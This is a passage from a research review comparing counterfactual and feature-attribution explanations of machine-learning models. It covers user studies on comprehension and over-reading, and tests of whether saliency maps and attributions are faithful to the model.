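Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to make counterfactuals themselves. They showed the students 50 handwritten digits that a convolutional network had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. The students saw both the correct and incorrect labels and edited the images to help the network label them correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. Four methods then produced counterfactuals for the same images.

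The students, even those told to change as little as possible, made larger changes than three of the four methods. The fourth method, Revise, made changes about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. The students' images were also much more typical of the correct digit. When the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off, it gave the correct class an average probability of 0.94 for the students' images, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the methods' images.

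A pilot with five other students and 30 doodles showed the difference more clearly. For example, when the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while three methods changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see and Revise found no counterfactual.

People asked to correct an image may not want the same thing as people asking for an explanation. Delaney and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the network better after seeing rotor blades than after seeing altered pixels. They also averaged the students' edits of each image before comparing them with the software's, which may have smoothed out unusual edits and made the result look more typical.

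Small changes are useful only if the reader can see them, which may explain why these findings differ from those of the alien game, where the closest counterfactuals worked best. A player can see at once that a number has changed from 3 to 4, but a tiny change spread over an image may be invisible.

### Computed quality and people's ratings

Researchers often compare counterfactual methods by calculating properties such as closeness and sparsity. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether these measures match people's opinions of the explanations. They had 167 online participants rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, all for models built from decision trees. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, covering whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

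They calculated seven metrics for the same counterfactuals:

- the number of features changed
- the total size of the changes
- the distance to the five nearest cases in the training data
- how independent the changed features were of each other
- how strongly two models agreed on the new class
- the trust score, which is higher when the counterfactual lies closer to known cases of its new class than to cases of any other
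- how much of the importance of the top five features, measured with SHAP, the changed features covered

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score was significantly correlated with the combined rating. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Combining metrics did not help much. For satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best of 127 combinations explained about a third of the variation, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

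The results also differed by topic. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, mostly positively for obesity, and not significantly for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the preferences would be the opposite.

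With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, so it may have missed weaker ones. It also measured opinions rather than comprehension.

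## Attributions and counterfactuals compared in the same experiment

We can't tell from separate experiments whether attributions or counterfactuals are easier to understand, because the experiments differ in their participants, models and questions. Delaney and colleagues note that the kind of explanation may matter less than other factors, such as how familiar people are with the subject and whether they have to predict an outcome or diagnose its cause. A few researchers have kept these factors constant by testing both kinds of explanation in one experiment, or by comparing one of them with a simple alternative.

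One plausible theory is that each kind of explanation helps people most with the question it answers directly. Attributions should help them say which features mattered, and counterfactuals should help them say what would change the prediction.

### Why the answers can differ

According to *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), a counterfactual explains a decision, while feature importance explains a predicted score. In its automated hiring example, the counterfactual involves the programming language Python, but SHAP, a feature-importance method, ranks Python below several other features. An applicant who changed those higher-ranked features might still be rejected.

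*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues) tested how often this kind of mismatch occurs. It used counterfactuals to check whether the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were necessary or sufficient for a prediction. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can alter the prediction, and sufficient if holding it fixed preserves the prediction however the other features change. Highly ranked features often met neither condition, and the connection between a feature's rank and these conditions was weaker in datasets with more features.

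A score alone can't show whether a feature is sufficient or necessary for a prediction. In the two-word review, Shapley values give each word 0.5 whether either word alone is sufficient or both are necessary.

### Finding out which features mattered

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, so that participants would have no earlier beliefs about them. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. In the training images, Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more often red and Peekies with ambiguous legs more often blue, and clear examples of the two animals tended to have differently shaped blocks. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal. A neural network learned to tell the animals apart with 96.7% accuracy.

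Because a program drew the images, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and count how often the network's answer changed. The answer changed in 41.7% of cases when they altered leg position, 7.1% when they altered the animal's colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background colour.

Participants saw one of three displays, each with the same number of images:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, arranged by the network's prediction and its certainty.
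- The counterfactual display showed the same animal changing step by step as the network's score moved from one answer towards the other.
- The concept display highlighted regions that matched patterns in the network's internal activity.

The network generated the counterfactuals itself, using the fact that it was invertible and could also run backwards. It converted each image into a list of numbers z and calculated a score, w · z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Replacing z with z + αw changes the score by α(w · w), and running the network backwards turns the new numbers into the counterfactual image.

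The 240 participants who completed the study were online workers with academic degrees. The researchers excluded 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The others judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
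|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the simple grid overall, but they helped significantly more people recognise the importance of leg position and colour. Many people missed the colour bias because they expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so a single blue Stretchy was enough to rule colour out. Watching the same animal change colour may have made that mistake less likely.

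Counterfactuals also led more people to the wrong answer about the background. The images' backgrounds changed very slightly along with the animals, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this concluded that the background was relevant. Their conclusion had some basis, since changing the background altered the network's answer almost as often as changing the block shape did. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

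People who saw concepts did worse than guessing. Some had expected the display to highlight only the relevant feature, such as the legs, but it often highlighted the whole animal. A highlighted animal could mean that colour, shape or rotation mattered. Ordinary saliency maps have the same weakness, but Sixt and colleagues did not test them. Their experiment therefore compares counterfactuals with a strong baseline, not with attributions.

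*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) compared attributions and counterfactuals directly. It used two small neural networks, one predicting a defendant's risk of reoffending (67% accurate) and the other a person's weight category (78% accurate). Each of 280 crowd workers saw four cases from one dataset, with LIME attributions, Anchor rules, counterfactuals or no explanation. The explanations were shown as either text or charts, with 20 participants per dataset for each combination of explanation type and format.

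Participants selected the features they thought the AI had used. Delaunay measured precision, the share of the selected features that were in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's features that the participant selected. The type of explanation significantly affected precision on both datasets. For the weight data, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with LIME. With counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than without an explanation.

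The correct answer to the question of what mattered depended on which explanation a participant saw, so the apparent advantage of attributions on that question may not be real. For one person in the weight data, LIME's main features were family history, eating between meals, high-calorie food, transport and calorie monitoring. The counterfactual named only family history and physical activity. If a participant selected family history, physical activity, high-calorie food and calorie monitoring, that same answer about the same network would have a precision of 0.75 if the explanation came from LIME and 0.5 if it was the counterfactual.

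Participants with low precision on counterfactuals may even have sensibly suspected that the network used more than the two features in the explanation. Delaunay acknowledges that participants could not know whether other features played a part. Precision therefore measures how closely people's answers agreed with the display, and is weak evidence of how well they understood the network.

The choice between text and charts mainly affected confidence. For the weight data, charts made people who had first disagreed with the AI more confident in their own predictions than text did. The reoffending data showed no such effect. Felt understanding did not correlate with precision or recall on either dataset.

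### Finding out what would change the outcome

Delaunay expected counterfactuals to do better on what-if questions but did not include any. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) came closer to testing this by comparing Shapley values, counterfactuals, a transparent explanation of how the whole algorithm worked, and no explanation.

In the preliminary results, Shapley values and the transparent explanation significantly increased understanding, while counterfactuals did not. Only counterfactuals and the transparent explanation helped people act on the result. People who saw Shapley values wrongly believed they knew enough to obtain a different outcome. They knew which features had mattered, but not what values those features would need.

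People also seemed to predict outcomes less well with counterfactuals than with no explanation. The study suggests that counterfactuals drew attention to the features a person could change, which left people less able to generalise. If this result holds up, a counterfactual could help a refused applicant plan the next application but make it harder to work out how the lender treats other people.

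Tests based on edited inputs have not shown the same advantage. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the counterfactual method (Decision Boundary) improved counterfactual simulation less than LIME did, though neither gain was significant. The edit in each question differed from those in the explanation, so participants could not rely on a change they had already seen.

What-if questions tend to be harder than forward simulation, as they were in the restaurant experiment by Waterschoot and Tintarev and in another study cited in *Features of Explainability* (2022). A fair test of explanations therefore compares people who saw different explanations but answered the same question.

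### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran the largest of these comparisons. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

Participants saw either no explanation or one of four kinds: feature importance scores, feature contribution scores, similar known cases, or counterfactuals. For each of 32 cases, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and any explanation, and then gave a final answer. Afterwards they took a test of their understanding and rated how well they thought they understood.

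*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and led to calibrated trust, which means relying on the model when it is right but not when it is wrong. For predictions about reoffending, the paper reports that feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. For predictions about forests, many of the explanations met none of the three aims.

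The difference between attributions and counterfactuals is less clear for understanding alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* summarises the experiments as showing that both feature importance and counterfactuals improved measured understanding. The disappointing result for counterfactuals was about trust, and people can understand why a model made a prediction without knowing whether to follow it.

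All four methods work with any kind of model. A later study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and tested two types of model of different complexity. Feature contributions still met more of the aims on the familiar subject, even when the model was inherently complex, and many explanations still met none of the aims on the unfamiliar subject.

### The house-price experiment

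In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether ranges of values make counterfactuals more useful. Their 236 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and nearly all had a university degree. The model was a random forest, trained on an artificial dataset based on the Dutch housing market, that estimated house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. It accounted for 77% of the variation in the prices of houses outside its training data.

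Each participant saw SHAP scores, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. The counterfactuals gave changes to the house that would lower its price by €50,000, either as single values or as ranges. The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the house's features, the AI's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. They were told the true price after each answer.
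2. For 20 more houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's price. Afterwards they saw both prices and any explanation.
3. For 30 houses, they decided whether to use the AI's estimate or make their own. Half of these houses had three features hidden.

The table shows how the error in the first stage differed from the error without an explanation. The figures are standardised and adjusted for gender, education and age. Negative numbers mean better estimates.

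| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Only intervals did significantly better than no explanation, though points narrowly missed significance. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, and the estimated advantage of intervals over points is only 0.041, a quarter of their advantage over no explanation. These results are weak evidence for Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are superior.

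Estimating the true price is also a weak test of whether people understand the model. Suppose the AI predicts €400,000 for a house worth €380,000. A participant can copy that prediction without understanding the model and be off by €20,000, which may be a good score. Someone who knows exactly how the AI calculated €400,000 and gives the same answer will score no better. To beat the AI, participants need to know something about houses or about the AI's mistakes, and they could learn about houses from the true prices they saw after each answer.

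People could also improve their estimates by staying closer to the AI's price, and intervals may have encouraged this. In the third stage, when all the features were visible, people who had seen intervals chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than people without explanations. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so a group that trusted the AI more would tend to score better.

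The target price used for the counterfactuals may also be a problem. The paper describes it once as €50,000 below the true price and once as €50,000 below the predicted price. If the software used the true price, a house that the AI had overvalued would have needed larger changes to reach the target than one that it had undervalued, so participants could have used the size of the changes as a clue to the AI's error.

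The second stage was a much better test of understanding, because participants had to predict the AI's price without seeing it. No group did significantly better than any other. Röber and colleagues accept that this shows limited transfer, meaning that the explanations may help people interpret individual predictions without enabling them to reproduce the AI's decisions.

This result does not contradict the large advantage for ranges that VanNostrand and colleagues found with loan applications, because their participants could look at the ranges while answering. In the second stage of the house-price experiment, people saw the explanation only after answering and then had to apply what they had learned to a different house.

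### Does each kind win on its own question?

The table compares what the theory predicts with what happened in the tests that asked a clear question about a model.

| What participants had to work out | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which attributes of the block animals mattered | Counterfactuals have no special advantage | They helped with leg position and colour but did harm with the background |
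| Which features the AI used for one person | Attributions do better | LIME did better than counterfactuals, but rules did best on the weight data |
| How to get a different outcome | Counterfactuals do better | Counterfactuals helped and Shapley values did not |
| The label of an edited text or record | Counterfactuals do better | LIME had the larger gain, but neither gain was significant |
| The AI's price for another house | Neither has a direct advantage | No significant difference |

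The second and third results fit the theory best, but in both cases participants could have found the answer in the explanation. LIME helps people list features because it lists them, and a counterfactual helps people name a change that works because it gives one. When people had to apply an explanation to an edited input or another house, neither kind of explanation was clearly better.

The block animals are the clearest exception. Participants had to say which features mattered, yet counterfactuals helped them find the two that influenced the network most, probably because they saw many counterfactuals. If the legs move in row after row, a viewer can reasonably infer that the network generally relies on them.

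The models differed too. Sixt and colleagues, Delaunay, and Hase and Bansal all explained neural networks, but the house-price model was a random forest. A fairer test of the theory would use one network, show each person either attributions or counterfactuals, then hide the explanations and ask both kinds of question about new cases.

### Preferences among six methods

People's preferences are easier to measure than their understanding. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 crowd workers an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers about photographs, short social media posts, spoken words and heartbeat recordings.

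Five of the methods marked parts of the input. They included plain gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM++, a more localised version of Grad-CAM. The sixth showed the training examples that the network processed most similarly to the input. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. Because every comparison had one winner, the average in each column is about 50%.

| Method | Photographs | Posts | Speech | Heartbeats |
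|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Plain gradient | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

The survey can't show whether people prefer counterfactuals to attributions, because none of the six methods produces counterfactuals. It does show that lay users' preferences depend on the type of input. Similar examples were by far the most popular for photographs but lost more than half of their comparisons for posts, where the nearest examples could seem unrelated to the original post.

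Preferences do not show which method helps people to understand the network. Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their results do not show that any method is inherently superior. They give the example of a method that highlights the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. If the network relied on the sky, the highlighting would be correct, but people might prefer an explanation that highlighted the aeroplane. Explanations that show similar examples avoid this conflict because they don't mark any features. A row of other aeroplanes makes the label look right whether the network relied on the wings or the sky.

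Anchor rules won only about a quarter of their comparisons for posts, fewer than any other method. In Delaunay's experiment with the weight data, however, people who saw Anchor rules were the most precise at picking out the features in their explanation. The data and displays differed, so the comparison is rough, but people can still read an unpopular kind of explanation accurately.

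## What people read into an explanation that it does not say

Over-reading means drawing a conclusion from an explanation that does not support it. Unlike someone who misunderstands the explanation, the reader gets the stated content right and then adds something false. In the earlier example, Anna over-read when she understood the line about "superb" but wrongly concluded that the word never matters. Carla misread the line itself, so a clearer display might help her, but Anna had no trouble with the display.

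### From a negative attribution to "raise this feature"

A refused applicant who sees a negative attribution may conclude that a higher value of that feature would have helped. Suppose a lender approves scores of 50 or more, and its model uses only the number of previous loans, n:

score = 80 − 5 × (n − 4)²

The score is highest at four loans and falls on either side. If applicants are spread evenly from one loan to seven, the average score is 60. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's score minus this average.

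| Previous loans | Score | Attribution | Effect of one more loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | −25 | +25 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | +15 |
| 3 | 75 | +15 | +5 |
| 4 | 80 | +20 | −5 |
| 5 | 75 | +15 | −15 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | −25 |
| 7 | 35 | −25 | −35 |

An applicant with one loan and an applicant with seven both see an attribution of −25. Another loan would raise the first applicant's score to 60, enough for approval, but lower the second's to 0. The attribution shows how far the score is from the average, but the right advice depends on whether another loan would raise or lower the score.

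Even applicants who know their own value can't tell from the attribution how changing it would affect the score. Suppose another lender's model gives a score of 35 for one loan, 20 for two and 73 for three to seven. The average is again 60, so an applicant with one loan again sees −25. But here a second loan would lower the score, so no single rule for reading the attribution would be right for this applicant at both lenders.

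Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that feature attributions can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves. The result covers methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, have both completeness, the adding-up property described earlier, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorem applies when the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks easily are.

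The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an attribution may still give the right direction in a particular case. In a linear model, a reader who knows whether the applicant's value is above or below average can work out the direction from the attribution's sign. Gradients give the right direction for very small changes. In experiments, however, Bilodeau and colleagues found results close to random guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn how a second loan would affect an applicant who has one, a reader needs the model's score with two loans.

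### Importance, other applicants and causes

A counterfactual can lead readers to a false conclusion about importance. Suppose a third lender, also with a pass mark of 50, uses

score = 90 − 10 × missed payments − 0.2 × percentage of credit used

A lender refuses an applicant who has missed three payments and used 60% of her available credit. Her score is 90 − 30 − 12 = 48, and approval requires 50. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest percentage change that would get her approved, which is to reduce her credit use to 50%. She may conclude that credit use was the most important feature, but it lowered her score by 12 points, while the missed payments lowered it by 30. The explanation mentions credit use only because a small change there was enough to get her approved.

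An applicant who sees attributions may correctly learn that missed payments lowered her score most, and then assume that they matter most for everyone. Another applicant, who has missed no payments but has used all his credit, loses 20 points, all for credit use. Chromik and colleagues observed non-technical users generalizing in this way from explanations of single cases to the whole model.

Readers can also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, such as education, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse, without hearing about any AI. Another group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000.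 A third group saw the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

People who had seen counterfactuals recommended acting on the factors significantly more strongly than either of the other groups did. But they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than did people who had seen only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a high salary. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference in how well they thought the factors predicted salary.

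An attribution can give weight to a feature unrelated to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on basic pay, but the application records only total pay and a housing allowance. A sensible model subtracts the allowance from the total to get basic pay. An unusually large allowance then gets a negative attribution, and a reader may conclude that people with large allowances repay less reliably, even if allowances are unrelated to repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give them weight.

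### Scores on stated and unstated information

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured what people wrongly read into an explanation separately from how well they understood what it said. Its 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms. They saw explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could guarantee the explanations were faithful, so participants' mistakes could not come from a false explanation.

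Each participant saw four explanations:

- Feature importance was a bar chart of how much each feature mattered to the model as a whole.
- The decision surface was a map of how one person's prediction changed as two features varied.
- The counterfactual was a sentence about one person's prediction.
- Model architecture was the equation or tree itself.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information in the explanation, and the other was about related information that the explanation didn't include, so its correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, when a counterfactual changed a person's glucose and body mass index, the second statement was that these were the two most influential features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the study's regression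 coefficients.

| Explanation | Stated information | Unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85 | about 24 |
| Feature importance | 68 | about 20 |
| Counterfactual | 53 | 39 |
| Model architecture | 50 | about 27 |

Guessing among three answers would give 33% accuracy. With three of the four explanations, participants scored below that on unstated information, so they were not simply unsure. They chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was correct for four. The quiz format may explain some of this, because people expect a question to have an answer.

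Participants who did well on questions about information the explanation stated scored no better than the rest on questions about information it did not state. When the information was stated, people who answered correctly felt more confident than people who answered incorrectly, but when it was unstated, the people who were wrong felt more confident. This second difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture. A reader's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have read too much into an explanation.

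The study concludes that explanations people find easy to understand are also more likely to mislead them. The comparison between feature importance and counterfactuals fits this conclusion, but model architecture fits it less well. The architecture explanation was as hard to understand as the counterfactual, yet people read things into it that it did not say significantly more often. Each explanation type also had its own statements, and some may have been more tempting than others.

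### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people to find out how they reach unsupported conclusions. None had formal training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card. The participants looked at the case of Alex, who had requested a higher credit limit. A neural network gave his request a score of 31, but he needed 50. They saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed fixed.

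With each explanation, the interviewees answered the same four questions: which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what raising it would do, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation had enough information to answer all four. The interviewees generally read the information correctly but rarely noticed when it was not enough to answer a question. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and based their answer on it.

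| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | What raising a feature would do | 4 |
| SHAP scores | What Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature's current value helped or hurt | 4 |
| Counterfactual | What raising a feature further would do | 1 |
| Single-feature curves | Which features mattered most | 9 |
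| Single-feature curves | Whether a feature's current value helped or hurt | 6 |
| Single-feature curves | How the model treats other applicants | 9 |

One person saw negative SHAP scores and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another assumed that the feature with the steepest curve was the most important. But Alex may already be at the top of that curve, where the feature is helping him as much as it can, or far from the steep part.

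The interviewees also assumed that they could add up the effects on separate curves to predict what changing several features would do. Xuan and colleagues list this among the supported readings, but it can fail in a neural network. In the two-word network, for example, a second word of praise adds nothing.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to choose a favourite explanation and use it for every question. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree, and some ignored it if it conflicted. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not solve the problem either. One person still believed the features in a counterfactual were the important ones, even after reading the SHAP scores.

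### Can a conversation correct over-reading?

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. For example, if a user looking at a curve asks which feature is most important, the chatbot explains that the curve tests one feature at a time and can't be used to rank them, and then shows SHAP scores.

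In an online experiment with 316 people, some participants used this chatbot, some used a version that only stated the limit, and some had a brief note on what the explanation showed instead of a chatbot. Each person worked with either SHAP scores or single-feature curves. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of these six that people got right.

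| Help before the test | SHAP scores | Single-feature curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that states the limit | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chatbot that states the limit and adds an explanation | 65.7 | 60.6 |

All differences within each column were significant. Accuracy on the answerable questions about SHAP scores also rose, from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the full chatbot, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

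The chatbot groups had an advantage on the test. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and some of the suggested questions closely resembled test questions. They may have learned which kinds of question to reject without understanding why. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The test came immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. Even with the full chatbot, people read too much into the explanation in more than a third of cases.

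The chatbot also made mistakes. In a check of 100 questions, it chose a suitable tool for 83. It ran on GPT-5.1, a language model that newer ones have surpassed.

### Stating limits and pairing explanations

A written warning is much cheaper than a chatbot and can help. In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told participants that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causes. This weakened the effect of counterfactuals on people's beliefs about causes. However, the warning addressed only one known mistake, and an explanation leaves out many things. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* argues that listing every omission is impractical, and that people may not know how to apply such a list. A chatbot can instead mention only the limit that bears on the user's question. Stating a limit can also make an explanation less satisfying. People whose chatbot only stated limits rated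 the SHAP scores as less detailed than people who had just the note did.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each covers a gap in the other. They describe the new information that explanation Y adds to explanation X as

H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two share. The overlap should be small, to avoid repetition, but not zero, or readers will struggle to connect the two. By this standard, attributions and counterfactuals make a good pair because they concern the same case and the same features.

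For the applicant who scored 48, the attributions would show that missed payments lowered her score more than credit use did, which would correct the false conclusion about importance. The counterfactual would show a change that would get her approved, which the attributions can't show. But both explanations describe only her case, so she could still assume that the lender treats everyone the same way. To avoid that assumption, she would need to see a case in which a different feature mattered most, or a description of the whole model.

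The 2025 proposal included no test with users. The interviews suggest that a pair of explanations may fail if readers don't learn why the first can't answer their question, but that evidence comes from nine people. In the online experiment, everyone who received a second explanation also received a statement of the first one's limits, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the pairing alone.

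## Whether readers can tell a false explanation from a true one

In the previous section, readers drew wrong conclusions from true explanations. Software can also produce false explanations, and a reader who sees only the input, the prediction and the explanation is unlikely to notice.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose a network labels a photograph "bird" and the saliency map highlights the bird. The map looks right to readers because they would have looked at the bird too, and the same map would look just as right if the network had relied on the branch under the bird. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because they would need to know how the model works, and then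 they would not need the explanation.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that when highlighting hid a model's reliance on gender, their three participants thought gender had influenced none of its predictions. That highlighting was plausible but unfaithful. The classifier described earlier used header words such as "Posting" to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. An explanation that lists "Posting" is faithful, but it looks like a malfunction to a reader who expects words about religion.

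A false explanation can help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore check whether an explanation is faithful to that reasoning by running tests on the model itself.

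### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Draw a saliency map for a photograph, using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until all the weights are random.
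4. Measure how much each new map resembles the original.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a neural network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative credits changed almost immediately. The outline survives because, with a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel zero credit whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, the digit's shape will show up in the map of any network, trained or not, and a reader will probably find the map sensible.

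In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later disputed what the test can establish, because the original used pictures with a single object. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps could be correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

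Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that maps of random noise do very well on the weight-randomisation test, because two such maps have nothing in common. They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after the later layers' weights are randomised. If a network's early layers ignore a patch of grass, the later layers cannot respond to it, so the grass should stay dark on the map. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients on the randomisation test, but better when the researchers covered parts of the image with blurred copies and recorded the effect on the prediction. Failing the randomisation test is therefore a reason to suspect a method's maps, but it does not prove them false.

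### Deleting the highest-scored features

Another check is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the model's output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the fall when only the top features remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

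In the two-word network, this check can reject a correct explanation. For a review with both "great" and "superb", integrated gradients correctly give each word half the credit. Deleting one word leaves the score at 1, so the explanation would fail a test that removes only the top word. It would pass a test that removes both words, because that lowers the score to 0.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted features. In the linear model *f* = 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 5, so an explanation should rank *b* first. If deletion instead means lowering a feature by 0.5, the output falls by 1.5 for *a* and only 0.5 for *b*, so the explanation should rank *a* first.

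Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models in general, the way features are replaced affects which attribution methods rank best. Replacing features with zero favours methods such as integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding random noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a network for photographs, using over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed with the replacement. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images similar to those the network was trained on. With most of them, the network still made confident predictions about images that consisted entirely of the replacement.

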